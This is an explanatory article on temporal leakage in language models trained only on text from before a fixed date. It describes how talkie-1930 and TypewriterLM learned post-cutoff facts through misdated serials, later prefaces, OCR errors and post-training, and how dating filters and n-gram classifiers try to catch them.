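# Temporal leakage in language models with a knowledge cutoff

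## What a knowledge cutoff promises and how later material gets in

A language model is a computer program that calculates how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. It writes by picking a word, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. Its writing depends on its training data, the text its makers trained it on. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which no text should have entered the training data.

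The cutoff is mostly a nuisance for companies that run commercial chatbots, because users want to ask about recent events. But a growing number of researchers impose an early cutoff on purpose. They train models from scratch only on text from before a chosen date, such as 1913 or the end of 1930, hoping to get a fixed record of what people knew and how they judged at that time. The makers of these period-restricted models also call them "vintage", "history" or "time-locked" models. One of them, talkie-1930, described 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels, according to The Decoder.

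Training text is rarely free of later material. Temporal leakage occurs when facts, wording or values from after the cutoff enter a model or its answers. For example, *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) includes an answer in which the model talkie correctly names Franklin Roosevelt as the American president in 1936, six years after its training text should have ended.

### How a model is made

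Training begins with a large collection of text, which the makers cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that actually came next a little more probable. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical historical model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights and was trained on about two and a half passes through 54 billion tokens of English printed between 1700 and 1913. This stage produces a base model, which only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions just as easily as with an answer.

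To make a model that converses, developers train the base model further on pairs of requests and good answers, written by people or by a stronger AI model. This is called instruction tuning. The model then produces several answers to one request, a judge marks which are better, and training makes the model more likely to give the sort of answer the judge prefers. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the judges are people, and AI feedback when the judge is another model. All training after the base model is called post-training.

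A commercial model can go through much more training after it learns from dated text. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gives a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, then describes post-training meant to make the assistant's behaviour fit the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution. Anthropic also says that it engages crowd workers for tasks such as selecting preferred answers, and mentions "snapshots", versions of the model saved at various points in training. Even the text used in the base stage can be hard to date. The training data for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, included synthetic data generated by other models (Anthropic, 2026), and a paragraph that a model wrote last year about 1920 has no obvious date.

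The word "cutoff" also means different things for the two kinds of model. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a cutoff of March 2025, it explained that the model's knowledge was "most extensive and reliable" up to that month, which is a rough statement about coverage. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) examines whether all the resources in a model's training data share one cutoff. It introduces the "effective cutoff", the date to which the model's demonstrated knowledge of a resource corresponds. *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (Ai2, 2025) summarizes the findings as showing that this date often differs from the one the developer reports. For a period-restricted model, the cutoff is a guarantee that later material is absent. A 1913 model that can describe 1918 has therefore failed at its purpose, while hazy knowledge of 1912 is only a weakness.

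### Why stop a model at a date

The most practical reason for a knowledge cutoff is to test forecasting. A model that has read about an outcome can "predict" it without foresight, and an evaluator who credits it with foresight commits the error known as lookahead bias. Evans's talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, which gave vintage models their name, proposes what financial modellers call backtesting, in which a model is trained on text up to 2019 and scored on its forecasts for the years to 2024. Such a model would know nothing of the pandemic, so an evaluator could give it the early evidence and see how well it predicted the next six months, which human forecasters often got wrong. Evans also proposes testing invention, by seeing whether a model trained on text up to 1989 could come up with the web, quantum computing or behavioural economics. We know that those ideas turned out well, so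 we can judge the model's attempts.

Economists have tried telling present-day models to forget what they learned after an earlier date, and *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) collects their results. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that models recall economic series even when instructed to respect an earlier date. Li and colleagues found that an instruction to ignore later knowledge left a 52% gap to true ignorance. Glasserman and Lin tested for hindsight differently, by removing company names from news headlines before a GPT model judged their tone. If remembered outcomes had been driving the profits from trading on those judgments, hiding the names should have cut profits, but it raised them on the period the model had already seen. Apparently the model's associations with a company distracted it from the headline, and this reduced profits more than hindsight increased them. That makes hindsight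 harder to measure, but it gives no reason to think that an instruction removes it.

So researchers try to keep later text out of the training data. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several families of models made this way, including TiMaGPT, twelve small English models with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022, and ChronoGPT, with a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. Both are meant for forecasting. The historical models have much earlier cutoffs and mostly serve other purposes.

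One of those purposes is the study of past attitudes. *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools* (Varnum, Baumard and colleagues, 2024), an opinion piece in *PNAS*, proposed that behavioural scientists put their questions to models trained on the writings of past societies. Michael Varnum, a social psychologist, told Feltman in *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?* that psychologists cannot run experiments on people from past societies, so they rely on indirect proxies such as divorce records or the vocabulary of books. Present-day models had shown some ability to simulate the responses of living participants. In one exercise covering 70 large survey experiments, the simulated results correlated at about 0.9 with the human ones. A model trained on Roman or Viking writing might do the same for Romans or Vikings.

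*History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth in Zurich, compares a modern model to a historian of the Munich Agreement of 1938, who cannot forget the war and the Holocaust that followed. To avoid this hindsight, the group built Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. The models' replies to moral and political questions are among the most discussed results in the field.

This use faces a serious objection even if no later text leaks in. Few people in the past could write, and fewer still wrote things that survive. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* therefore argues that such models reproduce the structure of surviving archives and do not simulate past minds or populations. It separates claims about texts, about public discourse and about what a population thought, each needing more support than the one before. Varnum concedes the skew towards educated elites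 and suggests reweighting the answers using what we know about the effects of social class. That knowledge comes from modern populations, which is awkward when the aim is to find out how past ones differed.

The remaining reason is to measure how far the judgments of people or AI systems have moved, which requires a fixed point of comparison. Living witnesses have also lived through everything since, and people can't put new questions to an archive. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) raises both problems and tries a model instead. In the study, 240 people conversed with either talkie or the modern GPT-5.5 and guessed its moral verdicts. Beforehand, participants in both groups tended to think that people a century ago cared more about being good than people do today. That perceived gap shrank by 0.87 points on a seven-point scale among those who conversed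 with talkie, and by 0.08 among those who conversed with GPT-5.5. The researchers attribute the effect to talkie as a whole, since it differs from GPT-5.5 in style and ability as well as in date.

The Zurich group hopes to use the same method to extend measures of attitudes backwards in time. *ProgressGym* (2024) is an early attempt from AI research. It trained one model for each century from the 13th to the 21st, expressed each model's moral leanings as a list of numbers, and computed how closely each list matched that of a modern chat model.

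*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) had listed the property these researchers want as a hazard. It warned of "value lock-in", in which a model entrenches the norms of one community and one moment while society moves on, but it made an exception for models meant to represent a particular community and time. A model built as a fixed record fits that exception, provided its values are those of its stated cutoff date.

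### Three meanings of "frozen"

People who call such a model frozen may mean that its weights no longer change, that the evidence it learned from ends at the cutoff, or that the judgments it expresses belong to that date. These are separate properties, and saving the model to a file guarantees only the first.

The condition on evidence has a precise form. For a cutoff $\tau$, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) requires of the base-training text and of the instruction-tuning text alike that

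$$\text{date}(s) \le \tau \quad \text{for every document } s.$$

A knowledge cutoff is meant to make any later text used to test the model statistically independent of the text that trained it. Someone has to assign each document a date, which for old books usually comes from a library catalogue. The cutoff covers only documents, so it does not apply to a judge who only picks between two answers without adding a document.

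A model's weights can be frozen even if its evidence and views don't come entirely from before its cutoff. Suppose a university trains a model on newspapers up to the end of 1910. One bundle of scans contains a commemorative reprint from 1955, catalogued under the date of the original issue, with an editor's note about the war of 1914. To teach the model to converse, the university has present-day raters choose the better of two answers on many topics, and on votes for women they keep choosing the one that sounds fair to them. The engineers save the finished model in March 2026 and never change it. Ten years later, the same question still yields the same probabilities because the weights are frozen. But the model can mention a war that began after its cutoff, because its evidence includes the 1955 note. Its view on votes for women is a blend of what the old newspapers printed and what raters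 in 2026 preferred, and the saved file preserves that blend.

An old commercial chat model is also an unreliable record of opinion at its cutoff, because post-training draws it towards the answers that its makers and raters want. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2023 as the end of the training data for Claude Opus 3, for example, but a stored copy may not show what people thought that month.

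A model's answers can also suggest a date earlier than its cutoff. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, an essay by a historian who tested talkie before its release, reports that when 100 copies of the model were asked "what year is it?", the median answer was around 1860, seventy years before the cutoff. One sample reply named Buchanan as president. These early dates reflect the age of the training text rather than leakage. A model with a cutoff of 1930 learns from everything its makers could find from before 1931, and much of that is Victorian. TypewriterLM's text likewise runs to 1913 but is mostly from between 1800 and 1900. Even without leakage, the output of such a model would mix the views of several generations, weighted by what libraries kept.

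### How later material gets in

Later material can get in through the training documents themselves. Levine and colleagues name two common faults. Some modern documents have the wrong date in their records, and some old ones have an introduction or footnotes that an editor added later. Scanned books also carry library stamps, catalogue numbers and donors' notes. Luo and colleagues mention a model trained on London texts of 1800 to 1875 that writes "Digitized by Google". According to talkie's makers, modern AI systems also tend to insert modern facts when they transcribe page images. No filter can remove what Evans calls the "shadow of the future". What survives from the past depends on what later people cared to keep, so hindsight has shaped the collection even where every page is authentic.

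The second route is post-training. Later material can enter through whoever writes or judges the training answers, even if the base model contains none. Talkie's makers used a 2026 Claude model as the judge and acknowledge that this "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically".

The third route is the prompt. A researcher who asks a model with a 1913 cutoff for its opinion of "the First World War" reveals that a world war took place and hints that there was another. Yakura and colleagues extend the warning to the whole system around a model, including any documents it looks up and any safety component that screens its replies. They add that asking the model whether it has stayed in its period proves nothing. Rewording the question fixes a leak from the prompt without changing the model's weights, while a misdated yearbook in the training text may mean training the model again.

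The later material that enters by these routes may be facts, such as Roosevelt's presidency, or language. For example, an earlier, smaller version of talkie came out of feedback training "speaking in listicles", the numbered lists of present-day web writing. Researchers recognised the problem of language early. In *Time Machine GPT*, Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues wanted their models to be uninformed of later changes in language as well as later events. Language is also harder to control than facts. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave a modern model examples of period prose to follow, but its output still did not match the period's style. Further training on such prose produced text that fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell it from genuine period writing.

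Later material can also take the form of values, as when a model with a 1913 cutoff defends a married woman's right to paid work in the terms of the 2020s without mentioning anything that happened after 1913. A filter that searches for later names and events will catch an editor's footnote about 1914 but miss this defense. Luo and colleagues say their own tests may miss post-1913 social values, because finding them requires prompting for particular answers and then judging those answers. The judging is the hard part, because some people in 1913 did defend married women's work in print. A modern-sounding answer may therefore come from a rater in 2026 or from a suffragist's pamphlet, and the answer alone isn't enough to tell which.

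## Talkie-1930: later facts in a collection of scanned books and newspapers

Later facts are easier to recognise than later values, because nobody in 1930 knew who would be president in 1936. The best-known examples come from talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion weights that Levine and colleagues released in April 2026. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They knew of no larger period-restricted model at the time.

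The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Much of it was already available digitally, thanks to the Internet Archive and the Institutional Data Initiative, which published a large set of scanned books from Harvard's library. The team used mainly English text because checking such a collection requires close familiarity with the documents, and the team members are native English speakers.

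Talkie-1930's developers chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because American copyright on works published that year expired at the start of 2026, making it the latest cutoff that let them use everything freely. The announcement gives no breakdown of the text by decade. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark for models that represent the past, supposes that later decades make up more of the text because publishers brought out more books over time.

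### What talkie knows about the years after 1930

The announcement prints the model's full answer about the president in 1936, which names Franklin Roosevelt and lists the National Recovery Act, the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act among the laws he signed. All three belong to the New Deal, Roosevelt's programme against the Depression. Roosevelt's name alone could have been a lucky guess, since he had just won a second term as governor of New York when the training text was supposed to end, but the model could not have guessed the names of the laws.

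Some details in the answer are wrong: it gives 1937 as the end of Roosevelt's presidency, eight years early, and dates two 1933 laws to 1935. A writer during Roosevelt's first term might well have given 1937 as the end of that term, so the source may be a misdated publication from the mid-1930s rather than a modern history. This is only a guess, though, because the answer contains so many wrong dates.

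The announcement is also inconsistent about which model gave the answer. The text attributes it to an earlier version of talkie with 7 billion weights, while the caption under the exchange names the 13-billion-weight model. Both versions leak, and the text says the larger one is "additionally aware" of some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The discrepancy matters mainly to someone who wants to repeat the exchange, because talkie's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, offers only 13-billion-weight models.

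These leaks do not appear in every conversation. In an exchange reported by The Decoder, talkie describes a second world war as unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", though its answer also mentions "smouldering animosities" in Europe. A tester who asked only that question would conclude that the model had no information about the war. The question calls for a forecast, and the model can imitate the many forecasts from the 1920s in its training text. The answer to a question that mentions 1936 probably draws more on the few late documents.

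The harm a leak does depends on the experiment. Levine and colleagues also tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could learn the programming language Python from a few examples. Leaked facts about Roosevelt would not help with that task, but they would spoil a test of how well talkie forecasts American politics in the 1930s.

### Late pages in old books

The team attributes the leakage to imperfect filtering of the training text, which can let through misdated documents and later editorial additions. The Decoder gives the example of a 1925 book reissued in 1960 with an updated preface. If the catalogue keeps the original date, the preface enters the collection as a 1925 text.

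The announcement does not include figures on how common either fault is. Some developers of smaller models have looked more closely. Szymon Kocur built *Wieszcz-XIX*, a collection of Polish print from 1800 to 1918, mostly from the Internet Archive, which is also one of talkie's sources. Kocur checked 3,978 documents that had reached the archive from outside the Polish digital libraries. Thirteen were scans from the archive's lending collections, which hold modern editions still in copyright. The date field in the archive's records had flagged none of them.

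Kocur took a smaller part of the text from an online library of Polish literature that classifies works by literary period. These period labels don't show when a work was translated. Eleven volumes of Proust got into the training data, although the French originals appeared after 1918 and the Polish translation dates from the late 1930s. Kocur found them only after training the models.

Later editors can add extensive material to old books. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a model trained on Chinese books composed before 1840. One medical classic in its training text still contains 2,741 notes by an editor from 1924, and two other books have closing notes dated 1914 and 1921. Liu also reports that another developer used Chinese texts from before 1424 and later found eighteenth-century editorial additions in 19% of the documents.

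Later prefaces are harder to detect by their language in literary Chinese than in English, because literary Chinese changed so slowly that a preface from 1890 looks much like one from 1790. But an English editor introducing a Dickens novel in 1938 also had little reason to use words that would have been new to a reader in 1930.

### Errors from transcription

Nobody published digitally in 1930, so every word in talkie's collection had to be transcribed from paper. Conventional optical character recognition (OCR) software, which matches the shapes on a scanned page to letters, handles complicated layouts and dirty scans poorly. The announcement reproduces a sample from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* in which "Emerald City" has become "Emerald Cit4" and much of the surrounding text is more garbled.

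Levine and colleagues measured how much such errors reduce a model's performance. They trained models on different transcriptions of the same pre-1931 texts, using the same amount of computation each time, and averaged the results over 63 tests. Models trained on conventional OCR reached 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. The team then cleaned the OCR text using simple search patterns that match recognisable artefacts, which raised the figure to 70% according to the announcement's text, or 68% according to its chart.

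Talkie does worse on average than its modern twin, a model of the same design trained on present-day web text, even when the team leaves out questions about things unknown in 1930. The team suspects that poor transcription is part of the reason, which makes better transcription attractive.

Newer transcription systems use AI models that take in an image of the page and write out its text. They are more accurate than conventional OCR, but the team found that they tend to insert modern facts. This is probably because such a system is itself a language model trained mostly on recent text, and it combines what is visible on the page with what usually comes next in its training data. Where the print is faint, it relies more on the training data and may fill the gap with something that nobody could have written in 1930.

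Conventional OCR makes different errors. For *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur tried to correct 20 short passages of OCR text by hand. In eleven, only 0.68% of the characters were wrong. Kocur could not correct the other nine, mostly because the software had mixed up the columns of a page or inserted a fragment of a neighbouring article. A layout-aware system might have made them usable. Jumbled columns rarely produce a believable statement about the future, but misread digits can produce a later date. In a nineteenth-century Polish encyclopedia, the OCR software turned the year 1289 into 1989.

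A team that wants cleaner text therefore has to accept a risk of invented facts, which are harder to catch than a late preface. The page is authentic, the catalogue date is right, and the insertion may be only a few words long, so someone would have to compare the transcript with the page image to find it. Levine and colleagues plan to transcribe their whole collection again with their own "vintage" OCR system, but they do not explain how it will avoid inventing modern facts.

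### How the filter works and what it misses

A catalogue date can be wrong, so the team also checked the wording of the documents. They built what they call a document-level anachronism classifier based on n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. For example, "the United Nations" contains two 2-grams, "the United" and "United Nations". The announcement doesn't include the list of n-grams or the rule for rejecting a document, but such filters generally work as follows.

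The developer first compares text that is certainly late with text that is certainly early, and collects the n-grams that are much more common in the late text. Each n-gram *g* gets a weight $w_g$, which is higher the more strongly it points to a late date. The program then goes through a document *d*, counts how often each n-gram occurs, and divides the weighted total by the document's length in words, $N_d$:

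$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{1}{N_d}\sum_g w_g \, n_g(d),$$

where $n_g(d)$ is the number of times *g* occurs in *d*. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the program discards the whole document. Otherwise it keeps the whole document. The division by length matters because a long encyclopedia would otherwise fail just by having more room for accidental matches.

Phrases work better than single words because single words are often ambiguous. "Roosevelt" is nearly useless as a marker of later text, because Theodore Roosevelt was president from 1901 to 1909 and "President Roosevelt" appears often in newspapers from those years. "President Franklin Roosevelt" would work. "New deal" was an ordinary phrase long before it named a programme. Such ambiguity may be why so much about Franklin Roosevelt got past the filter, although the team does not say so. OCR errors also make matching less reliable,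 since a garbled name no longer matches the list.

The invented documents below show what happens when the program scores whole documents. Suppose that every telltale phrase has a weight of 1 and the filter removes any document with more than 0.5 telltale phrases per thousand words.

| Document | Words | Telltale phrases | Per 1,000 words | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civics textbook of 1948, catalogued as 1928 | 80,000 | 400 | 5 | removed |
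| Novel of 1925 with a 1,000-word preface from 1960 | 100,000 | 10 | 0.1 | kept |
| Gardening manual of 1955, catalogued as 1925 | 60,000 | 3 | 0.05 | kept |

The preface has ten telltale phrases in a thousand words, twice the density of the textbook. But the filter uses only the average for the whole file, where the novel dilutes the preface a hundredfold. The gardening manual was written entirely after the cutoff, but it passes because it mentions almost nothing new. It may still contain 1955 phrasing and that period's assumptions about who digs and who cooks.

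A lower threshold would catch the preface, but it would also remove genuine period documents. The published word list for *Wieszcz-XIX* shows how easily this happens. Kocur had to drop "Stalin", which appeared as a surname in the press of 1914, and the Polish words for tank, airfield and aeroplane, which were all in print by 1918. Future dates also cause false alarms. One document from 1908 describes a loan with repayments until 1968, and a comic story from 1905 is set in 1953.

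Kocur required a second sign that a document was late before removing it on weak evidence. A document that mentioned several post-1918 years was removed only if enough of its words also had spellings that later became standard. The rules worked well on the terms they covered, reducing the number of documents containing "Hitler" from 331 to zero. But a pamphlet about negotiations in the spring of 1920 stayed in the collection because its share of later spellings was just below the threshold. Kocur found it by reading documents near the threshold.

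The drop to zero is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Liu points out about a similar table, searching for the terms that a filter deletes shows only that the filter ran. Liu therefore searched the cleaned Chinese collection again with terms that the filter had not used, and found at least four whole books apparently composed after 1840, one of which mentions the Taiping war of the 1850s. None of Liu's tests on the finished model had revealed this late material.

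Outsiders can't search talkie's collection this way because the team's Hugging Face page lists no public dataset. When they find a fact from after the cutoff in the model's output, they can't trace it to a document or look for similar documents.

One remedy for the preface problem is to filter smaller pieces of text. Liu deleted individual paragraphs that contained late reign names, modern publishers or modern scholars, which removed 2.1 million characters from 797 books and kept the rest of each book. For the novel in the table, this method would remove the preface paragraphs that contain a telltale phrase. It would miss the preface's other paragraphs, since a short passage offers even fewer clues than a long one. Levine and colleagues say they are developing more advanced classifiers for future versions, but give no details.

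### What a small remainder amounts to

At talkie's scale, even a very good filter leaves a lot of text behind. Suppose that one token in ten thousand is late:

$$260{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 26{,}000{,}000.$$

An English word takes about 1.3 tokens, so 26 million tokens are roughly 20 million words, or 200 books of 100,000 words each. This figure is only an illustration, because nobody has published a measurement for talkie. The assumed rate of one in ten thousand is lower than the rates in two other collections. The four late books that Liu found make up 0.05% of the Chinese collection, or five characters in ten thousand, before counting any prefaces or notes. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, late text from the literary library alone makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the whole collection. The lower figure covers only works that are certainly late, and the upper one includes every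 work whose author or translator lived past 1918.

For most purposes, 26 million tokens of late text among 260 billion make little difference. They will hardly change how talkie describes a railway journey, because thousands of genuine early descriptions outweigh them. But early documents almost never discuss the presidency in 1936, so when the model has to continue a sentence about it, it relies mostly on the few late documents. A fact that appears in many of those documents, as Roosevelt's presidency would, has a good chance of appearing in the model's output.

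Talkie gave correct details for fewer than 1% of the post-1930 events that Luo and colleagues asked it about.

### The larger model planned for 2026

In April 2026 Levine and colleagues said they were training a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and hoped to release it that summer. They also estimated that their collection could grow to well over a trillion tokens.

The team does not appear to have released the larger model by early December. The announcement on its website still describes the model as a plan. *Chronologic*, from September, tests talkie-1930, and Liu's October survey of period-restricted models mentions no successor. So there are no reports of what the larger model leaks.

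Luo and colleagues expect leakage to become a harder problem as these models grow. If one token in ten thousand dates from after the cutoff, a collection of a trillion tokens contains 100 million of them, and larger models tend to memorize more of the text that appears only a few times in their training data. The two versions of talkie fit this pattern, since the team mentions the war and the United Nations only for the larger one. However, the team does not say whether both versions were trained on the same text, or whether it questioned the smaller one as thoroughly.

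## TypewriterLM: journals and yearbooks dated by their first volume

A leak is easier to fix when its source document is known. The TypewriterLM paper identifies two likely sources of leaked answers in the training text of its model, which has a 1913 cutoff. Both are volumes of long-running American government publications, which the library catalogue lists under the year the series began.

Luo and colleagues took 97.7% of the model's 54 billion training tokens from one source, the books Google has scanned for Harvard Library since 2006. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) describe this collection in *Institutional Books 1.0*. It has 1,075,899 volumes, a little under half of them in English, and the public release contains the 983,004 they believe to be free of copyright. Talkie's makers drew on the same release but also ran a classifier on each document's wording.

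Most of the remaining 2.3% comes from books scanned by the British Library. Luo and colleagues added small amounts of parliamentary debate, scientific papers, court proceedings and pamphlets to widen the range of styles.

### From leaked answers to their sources

Luo and colleagues found the leaks by asking the model about events after 1913, partly with a benchmark called History-Event and partly by hand. When they asked for the year "the Republic of Czecho-Slovakia" was founded, TypewriterLM gave a full date, November 27, 1918, almost five years after its cutoff.

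Luo and colleagues found a passage about the new republic in the training text, in a volume of *Mineral resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. The passage dates the republic's declaration to October 18, 1918 and lists the former Austrian provinces within its borders. The model's answer gives the same year but a different day, and it omits the hyphen that the passage uses in the country's name. The team calls the passage only a "potential source", and the model may also have learned about the republic from other late documents.

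When a question mentioned a Civil Rights Act that abolished segregation in the USA, an earlier version of TypewriterLM gave the year as 1964, half a century after its cutoff. The likely source is the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, the chamber's official record, which began in 1789. A passage in it credits Martin Luther King and those who joined him with the Civil Rights Act, the Voting Rights Act of 1965 and a fair housing law. Congress passed the Fair Housing Act in 1968, so the volume dates from at least 55 years after the model's cutoff.

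The current version of TypewriterLM did not reproduce this answer exactly. The volume may still be in the training data, however, because Luo and colleagues list a better date filter as future work.

They have not found the source of another leak. One version of the model replied that a conference in Washington established the International Labour Organization in 1919. The Versailles peace treaty created the organization, but its first conference did meet in Washington that autumn, so the answer is too close to be a lucky guess. The leak might come from another serial, a misdated book or a fault nobody has noticed yet. With so few published cases, we can't tell what share of TypewriterLM's leakage comes from serials.

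### How a catalogue dates a serial

Libraries often use a single catalogue record for all volumes of a journal or yearbook. The usual record format, MARC, has a field that contains a letter for the type of date, followed by two years called Date 1 and Date 2. The Library of Congress' *008 (All Materials)* (2026) defines this field. For an ordinary book, Date 1 is the year of publication. For a serial, Date 1 is the year the publication began and Date 2 is the year it ended, or 9999 if it is still running.

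A scanned volume of the House journal from around 1970 can therefore carry a Date 1 of 1789. Luo and colleagues filtered the Harvard books by what they call the primary date. A filter that keeps every book with a primary date up to 1913 will keep the whole run of the journal.

The public release leaves out books with a known copyright, which might have excluded some of these volumes. But American law gives no copyright to works of the federal government, so a recent volume of the House journal is as free to use as one from 1850. This may be why both traced leaks come from federal publications.

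About a year before TypewriterLM appeared, Cargnelutti and colleagues warned that the date fields of periodicals tended to give the lifespan of the publication instead of the date of a particular volume. Their dataset also includes a one-letter code for the type of date, so a program can recognise most serials without reading their text.

Serials don't cause this problem when each part has its own date. The parliamentary debates in TypewriterLM's training text come from a collection that runs to 2023, and the scientific papers from one that runs to 1996. Luo and colleagues could cut both collections off at 1913 because the compilers had dated each debate and paper. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, the Polish collection, 94% of the Internet Archive documents are single issues of periodicals, and the catalogue normally gives each issue its own year.

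### Two rules compared

The Zurich group dates documents more cautiously for its Ranke-4B models. On Hacker News in December 2025, a reader who had often found wrong dates in Google Books asked how anyone could trust such a model. Göttlich and colleagues replied that they drop documents whose source gives an uncertain publication date, and that they use the latest date when several are possible.

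The invented volumes below show how the two rules would apply to such library records, with a cutoff at the end of 1913.

| Volume | Date 1 | Date 2 | Use Date 1 | Drop doubtful records, then use the latest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book of 1857, reprinted in 1983 with a new introduction | 1983 | 1857 | rejected | rejected |
| The same reprint, but the cataloguer did not know its year | unknown | 1857 | rejected, unless the program falls back on Date 2 | rejected |
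| Yearbook for 1919, in a series that ran from 1882 to 1931 | 1882 | 1931 | kept | rejected |
| Yearbook for 1890, in the same series | 1882 | 1931 | kept | rejected |
| Journal published from 1850 to 1900, reprinted in 1965 with a new preface | 1850 | 1900 | kept | kept |

For a reprinted book, Date 1 is the year of the reprint, so even the simple rule works if the cataloguer recorded that year. In their survey of dates in the Harvard collection, Cargnelutti and colleagues used Date 2 wherever Date 1 was unusable. That is reasonable for a rough survey, but a training filter that did the same would admit a modern reprint as a book from 1857.

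If the yearbook has one volume a year, it runs to 50 volumes, 32 of them from 1913 or earlier. The simple rule keeps all 50, so 36% of the volumes it keeps are from after 1913. The stricter rule rejects all 50, including the 32 that should be kept. For a serial that is still running, Date 2 is 9999, so the stricter rule rejects every volume back to the first.

Neither rule catches the reprinted journal. The Library of Congress tells cataloguers to give a reprinted serial the dates of the original, so neither date indicates 1965. A developer would have to identify the new preface by its wording.

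Date 1 can also be too early for ordinary books. For a multi-volume work, it is usually the year of the first volume, so an edition of someone's letters published from 1905 to 1935 is dated 1905. When a cataloguer can only narrow a book's date to a range of years, Date 1 is the earliest year in the range. Using the latest date solves both problems.

But a program can drop records with doubtful dates only if the doubt is marked in a field it reads. In one of the Library of Congress' examples, the cataloguer guessed the year and wrote "1969?" in the book's description. The coded field contains 1969 without the question mark, and the same letter that is used when the date is known for certain. A filter that uses only the coded field will therefore treat the guessed year as certain.

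### What stricter dating costs

The survey by Cargnelutti and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much text a strict rule would remove. They counted a date as valid only if it had four digits and did not belong to a serial. They also excluded records in which the cataloguer had not tried to code the date. Under these rules, 729,604 volumes, or 67.8% of the collection, had a valid date, and 346,295 did not.

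If the undated volumes are as long as the others, strict dating would remove nearly a third of the text. For TypewriterLM's Harvard books, that would be about 17 billion of 53 billion tokens. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because the team's filter must already have rejected many volumes that had no date at all. Cargnelutti and colleagues give no separate figure for serials. Their strict count also accepts multi-volume works under the date of the first volume, so it is slightly less strict than the Zurich rule.

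Most journals, law reports and government papers would be lost, while novels and treatises would stay. "Law reports, digests, etc" is the most common subject heading in the Harvard collection, with 13,906 volumes, and law reports usually come out in series. The training data would then contain less of what judges, officials and scientists wrote from year to year. This matters if researchers want to use the model to study opinion, since periodicals record arguments while they are still going on.

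A better solution is to date each volume from its own pages. In the yearbook example, this would keep the 32 early volumes and reject the 18 late ones. Luo and colleagues plan a finer filter that accounts for such problems in individual documents, but they don't describe how it will work.

People who build smaller models have faced the same trade-off. In *Making a vintage LLM from scratch*, the hobbyist Constantin (2026) describes building a model with a cutoff of 1900 and ignoring every document without a year in its record or text. Constantin also tried to date all the books in Project Gutenberg, a volunteer library of free electronic books, but was certain of the year for only 5,300.

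Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, used estimated dates instead. They wanted to train a separate model for each of five periods between 1750 and 1940, also using books from Project Gutenberg. They matched each book's author to a Wikidata entry and then asked a language model when the work came out. This makes many more books usable, but they tested the estimates on works published between 1550 and 1850, and three of their five periods are later than that. The method also dates the work rather than the edition, so it would not detect an introduction added decades later.

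### How reliable the dates are

All these rules assume that what the catalogue records is correct. There is little research on how often dates are wrong in large collections of scanned books. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur compared two dates for 166,648 documents, the year in the catalogue and a year in the document's identifier. They agreed for 98.6% of the documents, which leaves about 2,300 where at least one date is wrong or the two dates mean different things.

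The agreement may not show that the years are correct, because the same library may have supplied both, and a mistake in one would then reappear in the other. The date field did much worse on material from outside the Polish libraries, where it missed all 13 modern scans.

Among the valid dates in the Harvard figures, one volume belongs to the 1250s and another to the 1320s, well before Europeans began printing books with movable type. They may be manuscripts, or someone may have recorded when the work was composed. The years may also have been left unconverted from the Islamic calendar, in which the 1250s correspond to the 1830s and early 1840s. The collection has more than 4,000 volumes in Arabic and Ottoman Turkish. Such an error would not harm a model with a 1913 cutoff, but it shows that a date can pass a check for four digits and still be wrong by centuries.

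### Marks left by libraries and scanners

A correctly dated volume can still contain later text. Luo and colleagues removed library marks, such as catalogue numbers and the ownership stamp "Harvard College Library", using rules that match typical wording. They also deleted web addresses and stray web-page code, which had entered the text during processing.

TypewriterLM's cleaning rules cover some material that may be as old as the book, such as the price and the publisher's address on the title page. The cleaning also removed the names of editors and shorthand writers from the records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Title pages usually give the year of printing, so a developer who wants to check a catalogue date against the book should do so before cleaning the text.

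Cleaning a collection can remove much of the evidence of leakage. Kocur cleaned the Polish collection by dropping longer lines in which fewer than 55% of the words were alphabetic, to get rid of garbled text and tables. According to *Wieszcz-XIX*, those lines contained 47% of the four-digit numbers between 1919 and 2029. Many were probably prices or quantities, but the later search for post-1918 dates could only use the remaining text.

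A period document can carry a modern mark. After all the filtering, 3,021 Polish documents still contained web addresses, mostly watermarks that an online library had put on genuine period pages. Kocur therefore removed a document for containing a web address only if the spelling also looked late. A copyright notice or an ISBN was enough by itself, because it suggests that a modern publisher produced the edition.

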